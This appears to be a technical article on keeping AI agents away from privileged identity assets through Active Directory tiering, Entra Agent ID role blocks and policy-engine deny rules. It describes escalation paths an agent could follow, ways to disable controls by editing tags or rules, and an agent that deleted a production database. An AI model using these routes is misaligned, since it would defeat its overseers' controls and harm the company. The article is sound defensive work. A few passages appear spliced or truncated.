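- *Certificate services* issue digital certificates that accounts can use to sign in. Anyone who extracts the issuing authority's private key can forge a certificate for any user in the domain.
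- *Hypervisors* are the programs that run virtual machines. If a domain controller is a virtual machine, whoever administers the hypervisor, or the storage under it, can take over the domain controller. Microsoft's *Protecting Active Directory from management plane attacks* (2024), an event for Windows administrators, described this as an easy back door that organisations leave open without knowing it.
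- *Management tools*, such as antivirus, log collection and software deployment, often run a client program on each domain controller that takes orders from a central console. Many security products let their operators run commands remotely, so whoever can use the console can control the domain controller.

The last of these matters most for AI agents, because a company that wants an agent to investigate security alerts will probably connect it to such a console. If the console can run commands on domain controllers, the agent can too, unless its role in the console is read-only.

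Loder applies this reasoning to a typical network and keeps finding more that belongs in Tier 0. If a service account is in an administrators' group, Tier 0 includes that account, every server that uses it, and every administrator of those servers. He warns that some companies may find that everything they run is in Tier 0.

Specialists also do not fully agree on which objects belong in Tier Zero. SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero — Part 2* (2023) discusses nine more kinds of object that readers suggested after the company published its first table of members. Microsoft's list of privileged roles includes Group Policy Creator Owners, a group whose members can create new policies. Knudsen and colleagues leave it out because its members can edit only policies they created and cannot apply them to any machine. Devore, at Microsoft, avoids the question by recommending that the group stay empty.

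### A path from a help-desk agent to Tier 0

Suppose that a company gives an AI agent an account called `svc-agent` so that it can work through support tickets. The account belongs to no administrators' group in the directory. It might not have a tier at all: the University of Texas at Austin's version of the model, in UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model*, covers only administrative accounts. But the following facts are also true:

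1. `svc-agent` is a member of the Helpdesk group.
2. The Helpdesk group has administrator rights on a server called BACKUP01.
3. BACKUP01 stores full backups of a domain controller.
4. Each backup contains `ntds.dit`, with the password hashes of the domain administrators, and the registry data needed to decrypt it.

Each fact is an edge in a graph, an arrow from something that has control to something it controls. The arrows lead from the agent to a domain administrator's credentials. By following only the first three arrows, the agent could also delete the backups the company would need to rebuild its directory.

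A list of the agent's own permissions would show only the first edge. Let $R(a)$ be the set of everything that agent $a$ can reach by following arrows, and $T_0$ the set of Tier 0 assets. The test for keeping agents out of Tier 0 is then

$$R(a) \cap T_0 = \varnothing \quad \text{for every agent } a.$$

In words, no path of control leads from any agent to Tier 0.

The company should cut the second edge by removing the Helpdesk group from BACKUP01's administrators. The path enters Tier 0 there, because the backup server is a Tier 0 machine, and people who reset passwords have little need to administer it. Cutting the first edge would stop this agent but leave the path open to every human member of the group and to the next agent added to it. The third edge has to stay because the server exists to store backups, though encrypting them under a key kept elsewhere would help. Disabling NTLM would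 make the stolen hashes harder to use, but an attacker could still try to recover the passwords from them.

BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version of SpecterOps's program, automates much of the search. According to SpecterOps, it starts from a fixed list of powerful groups and other objects, plus anything the customer has marked by hand. It then adds every direct and nested member of those groups, followed by the containers and policies that govern them. The result is the Tier 0 boundary, and any control over an object inside it from outside counts as a path to be removed.

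The software can only follow edges it has data about. The directory records who belongs to Helpdesk, but it does not normally record which server holds a domain controller's backups. Until somebody marks BACKUP01 as Tier 0, the search could report that `svc-agent` has no path to Tier 0. SpecterOps acknowledges that many Tier 0 systems have no consistent identifying feature and expects customers to add certificate servers, credential vaults and deployment tools themselves.

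### Why the general problem has no algorithm

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible system of permissions, what access a principal could eventually obtain.

Harrison and colleagues describe a system as a matrix $P$ with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. The cell $P[s,o]$ lists the rights that $s$ has over $o$. Commands change the matrix if certain rights are already present. One command might let the owner of a file give another subject the right to read it, while others create or destroy subjects and objects. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands enters it into a cell that did not contain it. Leaks are not always bad, since sharing a file counts as one. They therefore advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking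 for leaks. An administrator can always grant an agent more rights, so the check should cover only what the agent could obtain without an administrator's cooperation.

The proof uses permissions alone to build a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps them in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the cell being read. Each step of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters new ones. When the machine moves past the last cell created so far, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine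 for every Turing machine whether this happens, so none can determine for every permission system whether a right leaks.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors elsewhere in the paper, but the undecidability result stands.

The construction depends on creating subjects without limit. If nobody can create anything, a system with $|S|$ subjects, $|O|$ objects and $|R|$ kinds of right has at most $2^{|R||S||O|}$ possible matrices, and a program could examine them all. Harrison and colleagues show that this case is decidable but probably far too slow in general. The search becomes fast if the program also ignores deletions, so that rights only accumulate. Each successful step then adds at least one right, and the matrix can hold only $|R||S||O|$ of them, so the search stops after at most that many additions. Because commands check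 only whether rights are present, a program that ignores deletions may report paths that don't exist, but it won't miss a real one. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in 1976 whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

A search for paths in Active Directory is a restricted check of this kind. It takes the present accounts, groups and machines as fixed, which makes the search practical but means that a clean result doesn't cover a group created later. The search can also miss attacks that need two rights at once if it only follows single arrows in the graph. For example, the DCSync attack, which copies all the password hashes from a domain controller over the network, requires two replication rights, "GetChanges" and "GetChangesAll". An agent could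 carry out the attack if it belonged to two groups that each had a different one of these rights.

### Keeping agents out in practice

The first step is to give each agent its own account and put these accounts in one dedicated group. Administrators can then use Group Policy to stop that group from logging on to Tier 0 machines over the network, locally, through Remote Desktop, as a scheduled batch job or as a service. Microsoft documents these settings as a way to keep powerful administrators off less secure machines, but here they keep agents off more secure ones. Denying network access to domain controllers would probably also stop an agent from looking up users in the directory, so a company should test that setting before relying on it.

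The denials have to cover all of Tier 0, not just the domain controllers. In the help-desk example, the agent reads the backup and can then sign in as an administrator instead of under its own name, so the denial on the domain controllers doesn't apply. Denying access to BACKUP01 for the agents group would have blocked this route even with the mistaken administrator rights still in place.

A rule that denies logon to a group also misses any agent that nobody added to the group. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of prohibitions, and their remedy was to list what is permitted instead. Tier 0 machines should therefore permit logons only from a short list of Tier 0 accounts, with the denial rule as a second barrier.

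Nesting needs the same care, because making the agents group a member of another group gives every agent that group's rights. Microsoft's *Implementing Least-Privilege Administrative Models* points out that anyone who can edit a group's membership can gain control of every server that the group administers. With the agents group, the danger is in removing members, because an agent that is removed is no longer subject to the group's denials. Only Tier 0 administrators should therefore be able to change the group's membership.

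Microsoft recommends that those administrators reach the control plane only from a privileged access workstation, a machine reserved for administration with no email or ordinary web browsing. An AI agent should not run there, since it would bring in the untrusted text that the workstation is meant to exclude. The workstation is also part of Tier 0, so an agent that controlled it would fail the path test.

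Finally, the company has to repeat the search for paths because some last only hours. For example, while a domain administrator is logged on to a server, everyone who administers that server can reach the domain administrator's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests an annual review of the accounts that can copy password hashes, but this would miss nearly all such temporary paths. Microsoft calls for continuous auditing in its enterprise access model. Running the search daily, and again whenever an agent's groups change, would be a reasonable compromise.

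### An agent under an administrator's own account

All of this assumes that the directory can tell an agent from a person. It cannot if an administrator simply starts an agent on their own computer. Netwrix's *AI agents can inherit local admin rights* (2026) explains that Windows has no separate permission level for AI programs. When a user starts a program, Windows gives it an access token listing the user's identity, groups and rights, and anything the program starts normally gets the same. In the graph, the agent and the administrator are then one node, with

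$$R(\text{agent}) = R(\text{administrator}).$$

The agents group and its denied logons have no effect, because neither applies to the administrator's account.

Administrator rights on a single machine can lead to wider harm. A program with local administrator rights can install drivers and services, schedule tasks under the machine's own system account, and read the memory where Windows keeps the credentials of people who have logged on. An attacker who uses injected text to take over an agent with these rights can search that memory for the credentials of more powerful accounts, much as the attacker did on Joe's file server.

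Netwrix slightly overstates how automatic this is. Devore explains that the Windows feature User Account Control gives an administrator two tokens at the start of a session, and programs run with the weaker one unless the user consents to the stronger. An agent started in the usual way would therefore have limited rights until its user approved a prompt. But users may well approve a prompt if they believe the agent needs to install something, and Devore describes the feature as an extra layer that does not replace other controls.

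Netwrix recommends removing users' permanent local administrator rights and granting such rights only for particular tasks, such as a single installation. It sells a product that does this, but the reasoning holds without it. Loder's separate accounts offer similar protection, because agents inherit no administrative rights if administrators start them only from the account they use for email.

### Cost, and how common the paths are

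Tiering takes a lot of work, and many organisations have not done it. Loder concedes that managing four accounts per administrator "gets hard to do", and writes that he still visited customers who had implemented none of Microsoft's guidance. Knudsen and colleagues partly excuse such organisations because, by their count, Active Directory had been in use for 13 years before more concrete guidance arrived.

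Published accounts suggest that unintended paths are very common. Microsoft's guide to least privilege reports that its assessors "invariably" find excessive numbers of overprivileged accounts. On some servers, the administrators' group contains dozens of nested groups and, through them, hundreds or even thousands of accounts. Devore wrote in 2025 that most domains have a couple of decades of accumulated permissions to review. One of his examples is a help-desk group with administrator rights on every workstation and laptop. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers exploit hidden relationships that organisations overlook, sometimes in trivial ways.

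None of these sources gives the share of networks in which an ordinary account can reach Tier 0. Microsoft's assessors and SpecterOps mostly see customers who have sought help, and SpecterOps sells software for finding such paths. Still, people with different interests have described the same pattern over many years, so a company that has never looked for these paths should expect to have some.

A partial effort is still worthwhile. Loder suggests starting with the few people who manage Active Directory and aiming for about five Tier 0 credentials instead of a hundred. SpecterOps recommends full tiering as the best approach, but says that customers can find and cut the paths without it. Excluding agents is an even smaller job, because the company only has to examine what agents can reach. A new agent account has no forgotten permissions, but it acquires them when somebody adds it to an existing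 group such as Helpdesk. Granting the agent its few permissions directly, or through a new group, avoids much of this problem, although an old mistake can still open a path to Tier 0 from an ordinary server that the agent administers.

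## Roles that Microsoft Entra refuses to give to agents

In Active Directory, a rule that keeps agents away from Tier 0 works only for agents that somebody has put in the right group. Entra ID, its cloud counterpart, can recognise agents by their account type through Entra Agent ID, a feature that became generally available in the first half of 2026. With this feature, administrators cannot assign certain administrative roles to agents, including Global Administrator, which controls a company's whole Entra directory.

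*Authorization in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* explains that many powerful functions assume "a human administrator with careful intent". An agent with the same powers might delete users or change security settings without being asked.

### Blueprints and agent identities

Each organisation has its own separate instance of Entra, called a tenant. A program that needs access to a tenant gets a service principal, which is the identity that signs in and holds the program's permissions. Entra Agent ID adds four kinds of object:

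- A *blueprint* is a template for a family of agents, and holds the credentials that the whole family uses to sign in.
- A *blueprint principal* represents the blueprint in a particular tenant and creates agents from it.
- An *agent identity* is a special type of service principal that represents one agent and holds its permissions.
- An *agent user* is an optional second account that works much like an employee's, so that the agent can have a mailbox or join a Teams channel.

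Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026), which reports about two weeks of independent tests, describes how an agent signs in. An agent identity has no credential of its own, so its blueprint first authenticates with the blueprint's credential, and Entra returns an exchange token for that one agent identity. The agent identity then presents this token and receives an access token for the service it needs.

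Anyone who obtains a blueprint's credential can act as every agent that shares the blueprint. One of those agents could do this too, if the credential is stored where the agent can read it. An agent that only reads logs should not share a blueprint with one that edits mailboxes.

An administrator can also grant a permission once, on the blueprint principal, and every current and future agent in the family inherits it. These inherited permissions are not listed among the agent identity's own permissions. The security company Semperis found that the stable version of Microsoft's programming interface omitted them while the test version included them, so an older audit script could undercount an agent's permissions.

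### What Entra blocks

Microsoft Entra blocks agents from several roles, including Global Administrator, User Administrator, and Privileged Role Administrator, which can assign roles to others. Agents also cannot join role-assignable groups, which are groups that can hold a role. Otherwise, an administrator could give the Global Administrator role to a group and then add an agent to that group.

Microsoft has already removed a third exclusion. In June 2026 its documentation stated that agents could not have custom roles, which administrators assemble from individual permissions. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker that publishes machine-written summaries of changes to the documentation, records that agents can now have them, while privileged administrator roles remain blocked. The change dates from about September and should help with least privilege, because Microsoft had conceded that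 some tasks might have no suitable built-in role that agents could hold. But an administrator might also be able to rebuild part of a blocked role from individual permissions, so a company should test which permissions Entra accepts in an agent's custom role.

Agents can also get permissions to use Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Entra and Microsoft's office services. An *application permission* lets an agent act on its own, often across the whole tenant. A *delegated permission* lets it act for a particular user, within that user's access. An administrator can ordinarily consent to either kind for any program, but some permissions are blocked for agents even if an administrator wants to grant them. Microsoft's Graph documentation listed 59 of these in May 2026, including `RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All`, which covers assigning roles, and `User.ReadWrite.All`, which gives full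 control of user accounts.

The list also blocks some permissions that only read data, such as reading everyone's files or the recovery keys for encrypted disks.

### What an agent can do with the permitted roles

Microsoft's authorization page says that agents can receive only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role". But in June 2026 the same page listed 84 permitted roles, and more than half had "Administrator" in their names.

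One role that Entra refuses to give to agents is Exchange Administrator, which manages a company's email. An agent with this role could give itself or anyone else access to any mailbox, forward incoming mail to an outside address, or delete mailboxes. Many websites reset passwords by email, so the agent could also take over the company's accounts elsewhere, such as the account that manages its internet domain.

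SharePoint Administrator, also on the list, manages the company's shared document sites and employees' online file storage. An agent with this role could make itself the owner of any site, then read or delete the files there. It could also relax the rules on sharing files with outsiders. Microsoft blocks agents from receiving the Graph permissions to fully control or even read all sites, but they can get much of the same access through this role.

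Several less familiar roles on the list also give an agent a lot of power:

- *Windows 365 Administrator* can manage security groups, as Compass Security points out, and so can give other accounts the groups' access.
- *Customer Lockbox Access Approver* approves requests from Microsoft's support engineers to see the company's data. An agent in this role would be the approval gate.
- *AI Administrator* manages agents. According to *MC1245636*, a notice from Microsoft to its customers, the role has gained authority over agents' credentials and over consent for the whole tenant.

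AI Administrator is the hardest of these to justify. Compass Security found that holders of the role could add credentials to blueprints. If that includes agents, an agent with the role could add a credential to the blueprint of a more powerful family of agents and sign in as one of them.

Tests suggest that the list is accurate. Semperis could assign agent users only 3 of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged (Global Reader, Security Reader and AI Administrator). It could also assign several roles without that mark, including Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which it considers Tier 0 in practice. That classification is debatable because email and document storage are not part of the identity system, but losing control of either would seriously harm most companies. The tests show that Entra accepts these assignments, but not that each service then carries out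 every command from an agent in that role.

Microsoft also says that the list of allowed roles and permissions "will evolve over time", and the change to custom roles came within months. A company that wants to keep a role closed to agents therefore has to monitor for new assignments itself. Microsoft's list does not establish whether any role should be permanently reserved for humans.

### Permissions that come close to the blocked ones

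Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 are probably harmless, but Compass Security classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous or relevant to Tier 0.

Two permissions that Entra allowed agents show how difficult it is to block powers by name. Entra blocks `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which lets its holder manage every application in the tenant, but it allowed `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which also lets its holder add credentials to applications. The other permission lets an agent schedule role assignments. In a demonstration, Compass Security used an agent identity with this permission to make a user a Global Administrator, a role the agent itself could not hold.

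An administrator would still have had to grant the permission. But a block that even administrators cannot override is meant to stop an administrator who is mistaken or has been tricked, and this one would not have done so. With a list of allowed permissions, the approach Saltzer and Schroeder preferred, agents could not receive a new permission until somebody had reviewed it. Microsoft may since have closed some of the gaps that Compass Security found in May and June.

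The exclusions also do not extend beyond Entra. Azure, Microsoft's service for renting servers, databases and storage, has its own set of roles, and Compass Security observed no restriction on assigning these to agents. The most powerful role, Owner, lets its holder delete any resource in its scope and grant others access to it. An agent with the Owner role on a domain controller's virtual machine in Azure therefore has a path to Tier 0. The Entra exclusions would not prevent a loss like the one at PocketOS either, because an agent does not need a directory role to delete a database. Microsoft advises assigning Azure roles only for the specific resources an agent needs, which an administrator has to do by hand.

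### The flaw in the Agent ID Administrator role

Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw that the security company found on 24 February 2026 and reported to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft had created a role named Agent ID Administrator for the people who manage agents. Its documentation limited the role to objects related to agents, but a person who held it could do the following:

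1. Add themselves as an owner of a service principal that had nothing to do with agents.
2. As its owner, add a new credential to it.
3. Sign in as that service principal and use all its permissions.

Silverfort demonstrated this on a service principal that held the Global Administrator role. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and by 9 April had deployed a fix to all its clouds, so Entra now rejects the first step.

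The cause seems to be that Microsoft built agent identities as a subtype of service principal. The Agent ID Administrator role was supposed to let its holders change the owners of agent identities only, but it let them change the owners of any service principal. Silverfort infers, from outside Microsoft, that Entra did not strictly check whether the service principal belonged to an agent.

Semperis explains that such gaps are easy to leave because an agent identity inherits more than 40 properties from the ordinary service principal, including fields for owners and credentials. Some of these should not work for agents, so Microsoft's programmers must add a check to every operation that could use them. If they forget one, the operation treats the agent as an ordinary service principal or, as with this flaw, treats an ordinary service principal as an agent. In earlier Entra flaws, a role for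 managing applications similarly gave control over whatever permissions those applications held.

The flaw involved the Agent ID Administrator role, which belonged to administrators, or to an attacker who had taken over an administrator's account, as The Hacker News reported. Agents could not hold this role in June 2026. The headline of SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges* wrongly suggests that agents were gaining privileges.

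Silverfort found that about 99% of the tenants it examined had at least one privileged service principal, and so a target worth taking over. An attack also required someone with the Agent ID Administrator role, which Silverfort says few organisations were using yet. The reports mention no attacks. Still, Jacob Warner of the IT company Xcape told SC Media that security teams should check for suspicious changes of owner between the role's introduction and the fix. This is worth doing because a credential added before 9 April could still work.

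### Who manages the agents

Agent managers remain powerful after the fix. In about 460 tests, Compass Security tried out which roles, owners and permissions could change Agent ID objects, and 60 of the attempts succeeded. Agent ID Administrators, AI Administrators and the owners of a blueprint could perform every tested action on it, including adding a credential. Let $R(x)$ be everything that $x$ can reach, as in the search for paths to Tier 0, and let $F(m)$ be the agents whose blueprints a manager $m$ controls. Then

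$$R(m) \supseteq \bigcup_{a \in F(m)} R(a).$$

A manager can reach at least everything that any of their agents can, so the manager belongs in a tier at least as high as the most powerful agent's. If one agent in a family of fifty can change the payroll system, the blueprint's owner can too, even if that owner is a junior developer who set up the first agent and moved on.

Companies should protect the AI Administrator and Agent ID Administrator roles like Tier 0 accounts, even if they keep all their agents out of Tier 0. AI Administrators have power over consent for the whole tenant, so they can probably increase what agents may do. The flaw Silverfort found gave Agent ID Administrators access to service principals far beyond their documented scope. Silverfort also noted that Entra's administration page did not mark Agent ID Administrator as privileged, although the documentation did, which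 could lead a company to assign the role too freely. Microsoft agreed to correct this.

The manager may also work for another company. When a customer accepts an outside vendor's blueprint, the blueprint's credential stays in the vendor's tenant. Anyone there who has the credential can create new agents in the customer's tenant, and those agents get whatever inheritable permissions the customer consented to. Compass Security advises against giving such blueprints high-impact permissions without a clear need and suitable monitoring.

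Microsoft also provides a much safer role for people who supervise agents. A *sponsor* is accountable for an agent but does not run it technically. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a summary of a documentation change, sponsors can disable an agent or delete it recoverably, but cannot re-enable or restore it. A sponsor's mistake can therefore interrupt the agent's work but cannot give it more power, and an attacker who takes over a sponsor's account gains little. Companies can name many sponsors and keep the number of owners small.

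### Whether agents need their own class of identity

Microsoft argues that neither ordinary application identities nor user accounts suit agents well. In a post about its Dataverse business-data service, Microsoft (2026) adds that an individual identity gives an agent its own permissions and audit trail, whereas a shared application identity would not show which agent did what. Microsoft has a commercial reason to favour a separate class of identity for agents, since Agent ID's features require a Microsoft Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licence.

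The chief executive of Teleport, which sells a single identity system for people, machines and agents, opposes giving agents their own type of identity. In TechRadar's *Overcoming the biggest blocker to AI production*, he calls a new tool for a third type of identity "the worst reaction the industry could have". He argues that engineers would have to write their access policies again for agents, and that systems that did not share the new identities could not recognise them, which would make attackers harder to catch. He wants agents to have exactly the same type of identity as the people who authorise them and the machines they run on.

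The best argument for a separate class for agents is that Entra cannot refuse them a role unless it can identify which accounts are theirs. The separate class also reduced the number of people who could take over an agent. In tests by Compass Security, two older, powerful roles for managing applications could not control Agent ID objects.

The audit trail is a weaker argument, at least in Microsoft's own product. Microsoft acknowledges in its FAQ that audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities by default. The logs record an agent identity's actions as a service principal's and an agent user's actions as a user's, so an investigator has to look up each identifier to find out whether it belongs to an agent.

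Entra's exclusions also apply only to agents that are registered as agents. Semperis notes that older agents made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, run under ordinary service principals. According to the documentation tracker, Microsoft began moving these to Agent ID automatically in September 2026. The exclusions don't cover an agent that an employee starts under their own account.

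Teleport's objection about duplicated work applies less to Entra than to a wholly new system, because an Entra agent identity is still a service principal and can use much of the same infrastructure. But that shared infrastructure also allowed the flaw Silverfort reported. A unified system could instead put a tamper-proof label on each agent's identity and refuse certain roles to any identity with that label, which would provide the main benefit without a new class. How reliably the system marks agents probably matters more than whether a vendor calls the marking a class or a label.

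### Acting with a person's permissions

The second dispute is about agents that work for a particular person. Delegated permissions are attractive here because the agent cannot exceed that person's access. In Microsoft's example, an agent that schedules meetings for a user named Alice can manage her calendar but nobody else's. Teleport's chief executive likewise wants an agent to inherit its mandate from a human owner, with access only to the data the task requires.

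Michael Scott, head of information security at Immuta, argues that an agent does not deserve the same trust as its user and should not automatically get access to everything the user can open. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he says that agents complete tasks in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions, and that an agent may work for several employees with different access. Immuta sells software that controls access to data, so it benefits if companies accept this view.

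The two sides are closer than they sound, since both want to restrict the agent to its task. An open-source proposal, Drupal's *Allow agents to have permissions, user or a role*, states the compromise most clearly. Drupal is a system for managing websites. When a person uses an agent, the agent would be able to do something only if both of them have permission:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

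If Alice may publish and delete articles and the agent may draft and publish them, then while working for Alice the agent can only publish them. ServiceNow's business software has a similar limit called role masking, which restricts what an agent may do after a user has started it (ServiceNow, *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, 2026).

Crane's own permissions covered the deletion at PocketOS, so this rule would have helped there only if the agent's own permissions had been narrow. The rule does not eliminate the risk of prompt injection, because an outsider's text could still make the agent misuse a permission it shares with the user. It also does not help when an agent runs overnight with no user present. Drupal's proposal gives such an agent its own permissions by default, and those need to be narrow from the start.

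With Entra's delegated permissions, an administrator decides which kinds of access an agent may use on a user's behalf. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), a summary of a documentation change, reports that Microsoft clarified in August 2026 that agents cannot ask users for consent interactively and that administrators must authorise delegated permissions in advance. This prevents an agent from persuading an employee to give it more access. The permissions that Entra blocks for agents include one that would let an agent use all of a signed-in user's access to the directory, so an agent that works for a Global Administrator through Agent ID does not automatically get all of that administrator's directory access.

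Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft sells for operating cloud systems, shows how a delegated permission can weaken a limit. A customer can restrict the agent's own identity to reading. But according to Microsoft, if the agent needs to make a change, it can temporarily use a person's permissions, provided that somebody with the SRE Agent Administrator role authorises it. This approval gate may be a good one if the administrator checks the specific change. Even so, an agent set to read-only can still make changes, and the damage it could do depends on the permissions of whoever gives the approval.

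Delegation can also bypass rules a company has written for agents. Entra's Conditional Access feature allows or blocks requests based on facts such as their source and risk. According to the documentation tracker, Conditional Access policies for agent identities do not apply when an agent acts for a signed-in user, because Entra evaluates the user instead. A company that wants to keep agents out of its payroll system therefore also needs a policy for the users they act for, and that policy may restrict the users themselves.

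## Deny rules in policy engines

Microsoft chose the roles that Entra's exclusions cover, and the exclusions take effect when someone assigns a role. A company can set its own limits by writing deny rules in a policy engine, a program outside the agent that checks every request. For example, a rule could forbid all agents from changing the keys that sign the company's software, whatever roles or tokens they have acquired.

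### Where the engine sits

In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a policy engine for AgentCore, Amazon's set of services for running agents. Agents there reach their tools through a gateway. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes what happens to a tool call:

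1. The agent asks the gateway which tools exist. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always refuse, so the model never sees it.
2. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The gateway intercepts the call and puts it to the policy engine as a request.
4. The engine compares the request with its rules and returns Allow or Deny.
5. The gateway forwards the call to the tool only if the answer was Allow.

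The engine uses Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation rules that AWS developed. A Cedar request has four parts: the principal, the action, the resource and the context, which is a record of other relevant facts. If an agent called `deploy-bot` tries to restart the checkout service, then `deploy-bot` is the principal, restarting is the action and the checkout service is the resource. The context might contain the time and the inputs that the model supplied.

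Some of these facts are more trustworthy than others. AWS notes that facts about the caller's identity come from a signed token, which the model cannot alter, whereas the tool's inputs come from the model. Suppose a rule permits deletion whenever the input `environment` is "staging". The model could send "staging" with the ID of a production volume. The rule would allow the call, and only a check inside the tool could catch the mismatch.

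A gateway also covers only the calls that pass through it. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the hosting provider with a token from a file, so rules on a gateway would not have stopped it. Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that AWS released in October 2026, blocks such other routes. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), the operating system confines the agent so that its commands, code and network traffic all have to pass a policy check. For configured services, the agent has only a placeholder, which the network gateway replaces with the real key as a request leaves the sandbox, so the agent can't find those keys in its environment and use them elsewhere.

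The service that receives an agent's request can also check permissions. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) reports that AWS recommends this for customer data, so that a database refuses an unauthorised request even if an attacker controls the agent.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

Cedar has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. Cedar's documentation explains that the engine evaluates every rule against the request and combines the results as follows:

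$$\text{Allow} \iff \text{at least one permit matches, and no forbid matches.}$$

Cedar refuses any request that no rule matches, and a single matching forbid rule overrides any number of perm
rules. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS notes that Cedar follows the same logic as Identity and Access Management (IAM), the permission system for AWS's own cloud.

The designers wanted people to be able to understand each rule on its own. Someone who reads a forbid rule knows that it holds regardless of which permits exist now or are added later, as is necessary for a no-write zone.

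### A forbid rule for roots of trust

Suppose a company lets agents change its applications but wants to keep them away from every root of trust. It tags each resource and creates two rules. In these rules, "write" means creating, changing or deleting a resource, or changing its tags or permissions.

```
RULE 1   permit  any agent  to write  any resource
         when the resource's tags include "application"

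RULE 2   forbid  any agent  to write  any resource
         when the resource's tags include "root-of-trust"
```

Months later a certificate renewal fails. To get it working, an administrator adds a third rule for `company-ca`, the server that issues the certificates by which the company's machines recognise each other:

```
RULE 3   permit  deploy-bot  to write  company-ca
```

The agent then makes three requests.

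| `deploy-bot` asks to write to | Tags | Matching permit | Matching forbid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout-service` | application | Rule 1 | none | Allow |
| `payroll-db` | finance | none | none | Deny |
| `company-ca` | root-of-trust | Rule 3 | Rule 2 | Deny |

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so nobody had to write a rule to protect the payroll database. Rule 2 makes a difference only for the certificate server. It was redundant until the administrator's mistake, but now it alone prevents the agent from changing the server.

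A company would have to write this differently in AgentCore. In AWS's sample rules, the resource is the gateway itself, and the thing a tool will change appears only among the tool's inputs. A rule could list the identifiers of protected resources, but the service that holds them would probably have to check their tags.

### Who may edit the rules and the tags

An agent that can delete Rule 2 is not bound by it. Biba's condition that the enforcing mechanism must be safe from modification therefore applies to the engine's rules and settings as well as the engine itself. Many companies keep their rules in a code repository and install them from there automatically, so an agent that is allowed to merge changes into that repository can edit the rules. AgentCore has a `LOG_ONLY` mode, in which the engine records its decisions without enforcing them (AWS suggests it for testing). Anyone who can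 switch an engine to that mode can disable every rule at once.

The tags need the same protection. If somebody removes the tag from `company-ca`, Rule 2 no longer matches, Rule 3 does, and the engine allows the write. Even without the administrator's mistake, an agent that can edit tags can tag the payroll database "application" and get write access under Rule 1. An agent that can change tags can therefore change permissions, but AWS classes tagging separately from both writing and permissions management. A rule that forbade only the actions AWS classes as writing would not cover tagging.

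A missing tag can be worse than a wrong one because of how Cedar handles errors. If a resource has no `tags` field, the condition in Rule 2 produces an error, and Cedar skips the rule. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the decision is then the same as if the rule did not exist. Skipping a faulty permit rule is safe because the agent loses access, but skipping a faulty forbid rule removes the barrier. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour so that an error in one rule would not make an application with 100 other working rules refuse everyone.

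Cedar's security guidance tells developers to learn this behaviour, and they can check their rules in advance against a schema, a description of which fields each kind of resource has. They can also write the forbid rule so that a missing tag leads to a refusal:

Rule 2 forbids any agent from writing to any resource unless the resource has tags that include "application" and do not include "root-of-trust".

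RULE 4   forbid  any agent  to change any tag or any rule
```

If somebody forgets to tag a new application, agents cannot change it, and the people waiting for the change will notice. Rule 4 has no condition, so a missing tag cannot make it fail. It also puts the rules and tags in the no-write zone for every request the engine checks. People would then manage both from accounts that no agent uses.

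### Open Policy Agent and Kubernetes

Deny rules work differently across policy engines. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, has no built-in rule that refusals override permissions. Its language, Rego, lets policy authors compute any result from the request, so they decide how permissions and refusals combine. A careful author sets `allow` to false by default and makes it true only if some permission matches and no refusal does. One possible mistake is to compute a list of refusals that the calling program never reads. If no rule gives a result, the engine returns "undefined", which the calling program has to treat as a refusal.

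A system that uses Cedar's policy language may not follow Cedar's usual rule that a forbid overrides a permit. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service that evaluates Cedar conditions but lets its operators configure the priority between permits and forbids. Before relying on a deny rule, a company should add a conflicting permit in a test environment and check which one takes effect.

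Kubernetes, the most common system for running applications in containers across many machines, has the opposite limitation. Its role permissions can only add rights, so nobody can write a refusal with them. An agent with several roles has all the permissions of all of them:

$$P(\text{agent}) = \bigcup_{r \,\in\, \text{roles}} P(r)$$

If an administrator gives an agent an overly broad role, adding another role cannot remove the excess permissions. Deny rules usually go into a later step called admission control, which happens after the server has identified the caller and checked its roles but before it stores the change. In this step, the server submits the request to a series of checks, any of which can reject it. A company can write these checks as built-in admission policies or send the requests to an outside program such as Open Policy Agent.

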